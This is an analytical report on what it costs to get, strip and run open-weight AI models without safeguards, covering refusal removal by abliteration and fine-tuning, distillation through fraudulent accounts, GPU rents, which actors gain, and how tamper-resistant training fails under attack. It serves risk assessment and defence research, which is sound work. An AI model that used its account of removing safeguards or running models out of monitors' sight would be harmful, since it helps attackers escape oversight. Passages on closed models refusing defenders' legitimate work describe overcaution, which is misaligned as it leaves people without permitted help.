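The study has limits that matter for estimating cost. Its main comparison used one run of the newer method per model, and it estimated the variation between runs from the small Qwen models alone. Nobody checked the automatic judge against human readers on the edited models. Refusal rates based on stock phrases differed from the judge's by an average of 7 percentage points per model, so an analyst can conclude very little from a gap between 2% and 5% refusals for two models in different studies.

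More importantly, an attacker can make more than 100 attempts. A model whose refusal rate is still 37 points higher after 100 attempts might take only a few more hours of searching to break, or it might require a completely different method, and the study can't show which. The largest model it tested has less than a twentieth as many weights as GLM-5. Young also didn't test fine-tuning, which worked on Kimi K2.5 for under $500, so a group could still try that if abliteration failed on a new release.

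## What the model itself costs to train, obtain and run

Removing the refusals is often the smallest part of the cost of an unaligned model. Someone also has to train or obtain a capable model and pay for processors to run it. Renting those processors for a month can cost more than removing the refusals.

### Training from scratch

Training an AI model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

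Pilz and colleagues break the process into two steps:

performance = f_a( f_h( i ) )

Here i is the money spent, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Chipmakers improve f_h, researchers improve f_a, and the gains multiply. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. At the traditional rate of Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period, for a combined gain of 44 × 11 = 484 times.

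These efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the largest developers. If efficiency improves sixfold, a group with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $6 million, but it remains far behind a developer with $600 million, who can now train one that used to cost $3.6 billion. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers' lead to grow in practice, because these developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep some of their best methods secret.

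The lead shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. Some kinds of misuse may also have a ceiling. If a model can already write a working attack on a piece of software, a criminal gains little from a more capable model, and the access effect matters more. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders will use their better models to build defences before the ability spreads, but they warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker.

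### How fast the price falls

The most useful recent estimate of the algorithmic part is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log(F) + b

The slope k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. When b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values give

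exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

so a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost

after one year: $100 million / 6 ≈ $16.7 million

after two years: $100 million / 6² ≈ $2.8 million

It would take more than five and a half years to fall to the $4,400 that removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, which would put the price after two years anywhere between $100 million and $40,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could measure in only three families of models. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. They distrust the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold a year, at which the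 $100 million capability would still cost $11 million after two years.

That work also estimates that hardware improves by about 1.3 times a year. Combining this with the sixfold gain would lower the two-year price to $1.6 million, but GPU rents rose during 2026, so the further reduction is unreliable. The example also assumes that the buyer knows the improved methods. A group that has to rediscover them must also pay for failed experiments.

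Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives a rare indication of how much compute a frontier model takes. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have usually been too high. At 4×10^14 FLOP per second and $2 an hour, the limit works out to

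10^26 / (4×10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours ≈ $139 million

By the same calculation, the 6.8×10^24 FLOP used to train GLM-5 would cost about $9.4 million. Neither figure includes salaries, data or abandoned runs, which may account for much of the difference between these figures and the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs in total.

Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, someone who rented 69 million GPU-hours without Anthropic's methods would probably end up with a worse model, so training from scratch is even less feasible than it looks from the rental cost alone.

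### Building on someone else's model

A developer can skip some of this work by distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude without permission, using over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they gained.

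The outputs probably cost little compared with a training run. Suppose an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, and the price was the $5 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis paid for its agents:

16 million × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $5 per million = $160,000

Training a model with 40 billion active weights once on all of the data would take about another 5,300 GPU-hours, or $10,700. The total is less than 2% of the estimated cost of GLM-5's main training run. But the copier must start with a capable model, so this expense adds to the cost of a main run. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the compute used in the final run understates what went into them.

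Distillation passes on what appears in the answers, such as a method for solving a coding problem. It passes on refusals only if the copied answers contain them, and it can't pass on the filters and account controls around the original model. If the original model declines a question, as Claude might with one about a pathogen, the copier has no answer to train on. General skill may still carry over, since a model that has learned to find bugs in ordinary code has learned much of what it needs to find security flaws.

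An open base model saves even more, because the developer can skip the main training run. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all the improvement came from reinforcement learning and other post-training. Z.ai's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attacks had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

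Z.ai calls this ability "emergent", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A year earlier, OpenAI gained almost nothing from extra cybersecurity training on gpt-oss. Z.ai's success shows that a skilled developer can now add a good deal of dangerous ability to a finished base model, though few groups have Z.ai's staff and equipment.

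### How far open models trail closed ones

Most people who want an unaligned model will train at most an adapter. They will avoid a full training run by waiting for a developer to publish a good model, so their main disadvantage is the delay. Researchers measure this delay by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by three months on average. In May 2026, it put the average lag since the start of the year at four months. Government testers have looked more closely at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated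 networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate, for GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open models | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
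| UK AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

*The CAISI lags run from the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched to June 2026.*

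The table doesn't support a firm trend. The British figures for hacking show a narrowing gap, while the two Epoch AI figures for general ability show a slight widening. The October estimate for hacking is longer than CAISI's for July, but the two organisations used different tests. In every estimate the lag is a matter of months, and it exceeds seven months only in the 2025 hacking tests.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its estimate for GLM-5.2 couldn't predict how soon open models would follow. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar point using a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier,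 but the best closed model had already reached 60.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-weight model, was still well behind the most capable closed models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what the public could get from them.

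K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies mainly to small and poorly protected companies.

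The GLM-5.3 weights, which Z.ai published about six weeks after K3's launch, closed much of this gap. The agencies' 24% for GLM-5.2 matches Z.ai's own 24.4, which makes Z.ai's 54.4 for GLM-5.3 easier to believe and roughly comparable with K3's 32%. Fasano and colleagues say that the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview five months earlier arrived with GLM-5.3.

The security firm Irregular was less impressed. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That standard is generous, since an attacker may get only one try. The result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models, and in separate tests GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

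Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to summarising the gap between open and closed models in a single number, because it hides which abilities lag. In Z.ai's own tests, for example, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on finding known security flaws, slightly above the closed models Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6), but it trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. An analyst assessing a threat should use the lag for the ability most relevant to it.

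Waiting for an open model is nearly always cheaper than training a model. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls to a sixth each year, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will still cost $55 million after four months and $35 million after seven. By then someone has probably published an open model that is about as good.

### What it costs to run the model

Obtaining the weights of an open model costs almost nothing. A 467-gigabyte compressed copy of GLM-5.3 takes about ten hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. The model's licence requires a safety review by Z.ai only for model-hosting companies with over $10 billion in yearly revenue, according to KIberblick. There is no comparable price for a closed model's weights, because someone would have to steal them.

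Running the model is where the money goes. A month has about 730 hours, so a server with eight processors costs

8 × $2 × 730 = $11,680 a month

or about $140,000 a year. That is more than two and a half times Anthropic's bill for modifying GLM-5.3, every month. At the $3.28 an hour that processors cost in early September 2026, the monthly rent would be about $19,200.

Users can compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, and the more they compress it, the smaller the server they need. KIberblick lists the versions of GLM-5.3 available the day the weights came out.

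| Memory for the weights | Share of full size | 80-gigabyte processors | Monthly rent for that many | Monthly rent in servers of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 217 GB | 14% | 3 | $4,400 | $11,700 |
| 365 GB | 24% | 5 | $7,300 | $11,700 |
| 467 GB | 31% | 6 | $8,800 | $11,700 |
| 801 GB | 53% | 11 | $16,100 | $23,400 |
| 1,508 GB | 100% | 19 | $27,700 | $35,000 |

*Calculated at $2 per processor-hour. Processors also need some memory for the text they are working on, so the smallest numbers are optimistic.*

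The smallest version gives noticeably worse answers than the full model, so the full model's benchmark scores may overstate what the compressed copy can do. Compressing the model that far saves at most $7,300 a month. The 467-gigabyte version looks like a better bargain because it fits on one server with 173 gigabytes to spare.

The model also just fits on a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, roughly as much as a month on the rented server. The owner would have no hosting company that might notice what the machine was doing. But the weights leave only 45 gigabytes for everything else, and a desktop will answer much more slowly than eight data-centre processors. It might suit one patient person but not a group running many attacks at once. Someone with less money could use GLM-5.3-Flash, a related model with 320 billion weights. At half a byte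 per weight it needs 160 gigabytes, so three processors at $4,400 a month would hold it.

Larger models push the cost the other way. The three servers that Kimi K3 needs would cost about $35,000 a month.

Few users need a server all month, and twenty people who trusted one another could share one for about $580 a month each. The developer's own service costs even less for light use because many customers share each processor. UK AISI estimates that an attempt at its simulated network attack, using up to 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's prices and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models they were tested against. A private server would have to handle over 250 attempts a month to cost less than paying Z.ai $46 for each one.

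For hacking, the cheap service may be all an attacker needs. The British testers met few refusals from the open models and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's by asking again. K3's safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks either. KIberblick similarly argues that publishing GLM-5.3 helped attackers less than the headlines suggested, since anyone who could afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. That is a fair point about ability, but the extra $11,700 a month buys a model that no company can monitor or switch off. It may also be the only model that answers requests hosted models refuse.

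## Which actors can now do it, and what still limits them

Removing a near-frontier model's refusals and running the model for a month costs about $13,000 to $16,000. For Kimi K2.5, removal costs up to $1,500, including wages, and renting a server costs $11,700. For GLM-5.3, removal costs $4,400 in compute, not counting wages, and the rent is the same. Many small businesses could afford either. Few users have to pay the full amount, though, because other people have already removed the refusals and give away or sell the modified models.

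### The supply of modified models

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models there in May, up from about 600 in 2024. The July figure covers more tags than the May one, so the tenfold rise from 2024 to May 2026 is a better guide to growth than the difference between the two.

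Both figures count listings, so one model published in several compressed sizes can be counted several times. A small model that answers everything may also contain very little knowledge. But the listings do include leading models. One uploader claims that a modified GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, within the 2% to 12% range Anthropic measured for its own version. By 11 November the same uploader was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026). If it published them on that date, the modified version took a week at most.

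Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals doesn't clearly fall under that rule. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still online a month later, and the company did not explain why it had treated them differently. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees that as different from giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed.

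People without the hardware can pay for access instead. SC Media reported that an American startup began offering a modified GLM-5.3 through a web browser and a programming interface in September 2026. The service costs $20 a month according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026), but the figure comes from a small news site and deserves some caution. Mills also reports tests that removed major models' safeguards in under ten minutes. That is consistent with Volkov's results for small models, but it doesn't show how long the process would take for a model the size of GLM-5.3. By late October, a second company was selling access to a stripped DeepSeek model.

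One month's rent on a server would pay for 48 years of a $20-a-month subscription, though the subscription presumably limits usage. The company providing it can also keep records and close the customer's account. So it is still hard to get a model that is near the frontier, cheap and private. A hosted model is capable and cheap, but its operator can see the requests. A desktop computer that can run GLM-5.3 keeps them private but costs over €10,000 and answers slowly. A small model on a home computer is cheap and private but much weaker.

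Criminals could get around this by running hosted services for one another. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects a "dark economy" in access to open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. The operators wouldn't willingly help the police. The police could seize their servers, but action against similar services has had mixed results. An international police operation has disrupted many criminal services since 2024, according to Lawfare, but one malware service it hit in May 2024 was back by October, and another returned within three months.

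### What each actor still lacks

| Actor | Likely source of an unaligned model | Approximate cost | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lone individual | Hosted service, or a small model at home | $20 a month or less | Expertise in the harmful field; for most people, intent |
| Criminal group | Ready-made model on a rented server | $11,700 a month | Expertise in carrying out the rest of the crime |
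| Extremist organisation | Hosted service, or a small model at home | $20 a month or less | Expertise and practical means |
| Company | Its own modified model | $16,000 in the first month, plus wages | Intent, including fear of the law |
| State | Its own model, a modified open one or a stolen closed one | Affordable in every case except perhaps training | Access to the best closed weights |
| Insider at a lab | A helpful-only version that already exists | Nothing for removal | Intent, then hardware if the weights leave the lab |

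*Server costs assume $2 per processor-hour and a compressed GLM-5.3.*

A lone individual no longer needs to know anything about modifying models. How much other expertise they need depends on the kind of harm, and for hacking it has fallen a long way. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético*, summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. An Anthropic expert gave the model less than an hour of attention over a day. In another case, a working attack on a publicly known flaw cost $20.40. But the expert in the browser test knew which leads to follow, so the test can't show what a beginner would have achieved.

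Finding a particular person may take even less skill. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on tasks such as locating someone from fragments of information and engineering a drone to hit a moving target. On some tasks, the models did what only a small number of highly trained people could do before. A model that doesn't refuse removes more of the obstacles for a stalker looking for an ex-partner, who needs only the location, than for someone who must still build and fly a drone.

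An unaligned model would not be enough for someone working alone to make a biological weapon. Even after OpenAI's extra training, gpt-oss was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The person would also need materials, equipment and practice, since a model can explain a technique without giving its user the skill to carry it out.

For a criminal group, the $11,700 a month is an ordinary business expense if its attacks bring in more. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its limits, and some had persuaded the model to explain how. Travis Lanham, founder and technology chief of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the model could also help attackers tailor their next steps once inside a network.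 These groups may not bother to remove the safeguards, because open models rarely refused the British testers.

Criminals need more than a good model to make money. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that steals files from anyone who opens it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to host the page, get victims to visit it, and make money from what it steals before Firefox's developers fix the flaw. Established groups already have people for those jobs, but a new group has to find them, and an AI agent can supply only some of the skill.

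### Extremists and Hadley's test

In July 2026 the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism announced the first results of a benchmark for terrorist misuse in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. Adam Hadley, its executive director, reports that the testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They tested 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse they had listed. Each request was a single question, and the testers did not try to trick the model or ask again after a refusal.

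About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker usable help. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned the user about the danger but answered anyway. They refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. They complied 17% of the time when the user admitted wanting to cause harm, and 42% of the time when the user made the same request but claimed to be a researcher.

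Two of the 27 were models with their safeguards removed that anyone could download. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are a small sample, but the result agrees with what other researchers have found in models without safeguards.

The testers also checked whether the models provided more than a web search would. They used an AI agent to run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results, and nine of those models gave accurate and usable instructions. One such answer was enough for a model to be counted, out of about 90 per model on average, so the counts don't show how often models give such answers.

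Hadley calls the results a lower bound because real users ask again when a model refuses. That is fair as a claim about how often models comply, but it doesn't follow that attacks would be more common than the results suggest, since an attacker who gets a usable answer still has to do all the offline work.

Sceptics point out that terrorists have usually chosen technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley agrees, but argues that a stripped frontier model on private hardware now fits that description and also leaves no account or log for anyone to find. At present no single option has all those advantages. A small cell would have to spend over €10,000 on a computer to run GLM-5.3 privately, or pay $20 and let a company see its requests. The small model it could run free on a laptop comes closest, and Hadley's argument is most convincing for that option. Planning a route or avoiding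 surveillance may not need a frontier model, and the released models in the test already helped with many such requests.

Hadley also concedes that organisations are slow to adopt AI and that terrorist groups are unlikely to be quicker. Hadley worries more about people who radicalise themselves online, whom a model could advise and encourage over many conversations. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an assistant. The count covers at least 11 AI tools and doesn't separate modified models from ordinary ones, so it is evidence that attackers use AI but provides little evidence of how much they gain from removing safeguards.

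### Companies, states and insiders

A company with a few engineers can do all the work itself, and many have good reasons to, such as testing their own defences. Law, contracts and reputation keep most of them from going further. Companies matter more as suppliers of modified models than as attackers. The startup that sells access to GLM-5.3 "minus many of the usual safeguards", as Gizmodo puts it, paid for the modification once. Each customer now pays less per month than it costs to rent one server for an hour and a half.

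A large state can afford everything on the list. It already employs skilled hackers and weapons designers, so an open model mostly helps it do more of the same work. In October 2026, suspected China-linked attackers used AI to help take over 25 servers and get into a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). China also has several of the best open-model developers, so it doesn't need to remove refusals from an existing model to get a capable unaligned one. But it can't download the closed models that are some months ahead of the open ones.

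Smaller states have more to gain from open models. If a model can do intelligence work that once needed scarce experts, a government without a large intelligence service can get some of that ability for the price of a few servers, which is tiny compared with a defence budget.

An insider at a leading lab has the access that states lack. Someone authorised to use a helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests, can misuse it without copying anything, though the lab may notice because the model runs on its machines. An insider who copies the weights has to find somewhere to run them. Servers for a full-size copy of GLM-5.3 cost about $35,000 a month, and those for a leading closed model could cost more. Few employees could pay that for long, but a state could, so an insider working for a state is a greater concern than one acting alone.

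### How much risk removal adds

Whether these abilities make the world much more dangerous depends on what people could do without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. An assessor first describes a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The assessor next examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse had each covered only some of these steps, which helps explain why people disagreed so much about the danger.

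The framework makes Hadley's numbers less alarming. A terrorist can hide their purpose, so the stripped models' compliance rates of 89% and 100% are best compared with the 42% rate for ordinary models when the user posed as a researcher. By that measure, removing safeguards roughly doubles compliance. It would look like a five- or sixfold increase if compared with the 17% rate for users who admit their purpose. Both comparisons are rough, because the 17% and 42% are averages over many models, and the original versions of the two stripped models may have behaved differently.

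It has a weakness when releases come every few weeks. Each new open model adds only a little to the one before, so every release can look acceptable while the total keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected damage by 10%, the damage after the tenth is

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed date, such as the year before the first open model that could build complete cyberattacks.

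Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, applied similar reasoning to GLM-5.3. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed", and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also argued that if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine, though security incidents would have increased in a way that looked like an acceleration of existing trends. Lambert saw warnings about open models as a falsifiable prediction that was so far failing.

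How much can the lack of attribution show? Suppose each serious attack with GLM-5.3 has a chance p of being publicly traced to the model within a month, and there were n such attacks. If the attacks are independent, the chance that nobody traces any of them is

(1 − p)^n

If each attack had a 5% chance of leaving a public trace, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten attacks would leave none 60% of the time, and a hundred would leave none less than 1% of the time. The absence of public traces is therefore weak evidence against a handful of serious attacks and much better evidence against hundreds.

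The true value of p is probably low. A closed model's developer can search its records for attacks and publish a report, but when an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, nobody else has the records. Blanco also reports Lambert's point that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models, not open ones. We would expect this even if attackers used both equally, because only developers of closed models can search the records.

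The argument is stronger against the most dramatic predictions. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. A quiet first month is evidence that the release didn't lead straight to disaster, but it is little help in predicting the following year, because attackers need time to learn what a new model can do. Lambert admitted to having much to learn about cybersecurity and said the true answer would take years.

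Researchers disclosed a series of critical software flaws in October, including PHP2Shell, which attackers soon exploited. They stole password data and login secrets from a European government body, with signs that they had used an AI agent, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Those signs don't identify the model behind the agent, so the attack neither confirms nor refutes Lambert's claim about GLM-5.3. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" understated a period of expensive and forced change for anyone who hadn't expected one.

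Others have made the same case using closed models. In its review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on many hacking tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is useful evidence that ability alone doesn't produce disaster, but poor evidence about unaligned open models, because OpenAI can monitor GPT-5.5's users and close their accounts.

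### What defenders and researchers gain

Defenders use open models too, sometimes because closed ones refuse their requests. Axios reported in August that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models because guardrails prevented the leading American models from helping. An investigator has to examine malicious code and reconstruct an attack, which can look much like planning one. The co-founder of the startup selling the modified GLM-5.3 similarly told reporters that defenders need to "move as fast as possible" and can do so by imitating attackers.

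The Hugging Face case is good evidence for weak or adjustable refusals in security work. It doesn't show that defenders need a model with no refusals, since GLM-5.2 was useful to the company without anyone having to publish a version stripped of its safeguards. A closed developer could also meet the need by giving vetted users a less restricted model. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say that its selected partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such a programme leaves out defenders the developer hasn't chosen, most obviously small software projects, though Z.ai has offered to scan open-source code for them with a GLM model.

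Researchers also benefit, because they need to take refusals out of some models to study how refusal works or to test defences against removal. Andrew Arditi, one of the founders of this research, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the public supply. The developer of a popular removal tool was untroubled and said that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Such a model would suit both a defender testing a network and a criminal attacking it.

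Who benefits depends largely on timing. Anthropic's partners had about five months to look for flaws before a comparable open model appeared. When a developer publishes weights, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day, but defenders have to write a fix and wait for everyone to install it, while attackers can target any machine that hasn't been updated. A well-staffed company may still have the advantage because it can search its own code before anyone else does, but a hospital running old software probably won't.

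The defensive benefits are also concentrated in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step towards fixing it. A security team can patch the software that GLM-5.3 breaks into, but no comparable fix protects a person a stalker has located or a crowd an extremist plans to attack.

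## How far developers can raise the cost of removal

Developers who publish a model's weights can't stop people from modifying them, but they can try to make removing the safeguards less worthwhile. One strategy is to train the model so that its refusals survive further training. The other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that even with its refusals removed, it can give little help on the subject. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious.

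### Training a model to keep its refusals

Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing as it stands. Tamper-resistant training rewards it for refusing after someone has attacked it. In the best-known method, TAR (short for tampering attack resistance), the developer simulates a harmful fine-tuning run, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

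average over simulated attacks a of H(a(θ)) + λ × D(θ)

Here a(θ) is the model after attack a, H measures how strongly that model favours harmful answers over refusals, and D measures how much the defence has changed the model's ordinary behaviour. The number λ sets the balance between resistance and usefulness. SEAM, another method, is designed to shape the weights so that training on harmful answers also damages the model's general ability.

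The average covers only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate. Casper and colleagues note that the published methods each train against a narrow class of attack, and the results have suffered in later tests. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other teams, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on several examples, so the difference is smaller than it looks.)

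Several hundred training steps cost only a few dollars. At about 30,000 tokens a step, 300 steps use 9 million tokens. For a model with 40 billion active weights, that takes about 1.5 GPU-hours, or $3, by the usual rule of thumb for training compute.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared defences under the same conditions, because earlier studies had each used their own attacks and measures. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of one Llama model, each with a published defence built in. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, made 40 attempts to tune each kind, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a broad exam by no more than a tenth. An automatic judge scored from 0 to 1 how compliant, detailed and persuasive the answers to harmful requests were.

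Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. TAR did best of the five built-in defences in the worst case, lowering the Llama model's highest score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR version got only 18% on the exam before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would want to release a model that had lost more than half its exam score in exchange for so little protection.

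Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with about 8 billion weights. Four of the defences barely changed average harmfulness after deliberate tampering. Two others reduced the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, but the models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

A further experiment by Hossain and colleagues may explain some of the optimistic claims. They weakened an attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of the training data harmful. A carefully tuned defence then cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but under the full-strength attack the score was 0.82 or higher with every version of the two defences they tuned. Such a defence could be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning, because the company can limit and screen its customers' training, but nobody can impose those limits on a person who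 holds the weights.

Most of these models are very small by current standards. In preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, tampering raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.93, so size alone gave no protection. Some newer models with no special defence seem to resist abliteration better than older ones, but Young's comparison found no consistent trend.

TAR and SEAM both defend a model against an attacker who trains it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested them against abliteration and an even simpler trick, neither of which involves ordinary training. In protected models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, the share of harmful requests answered rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

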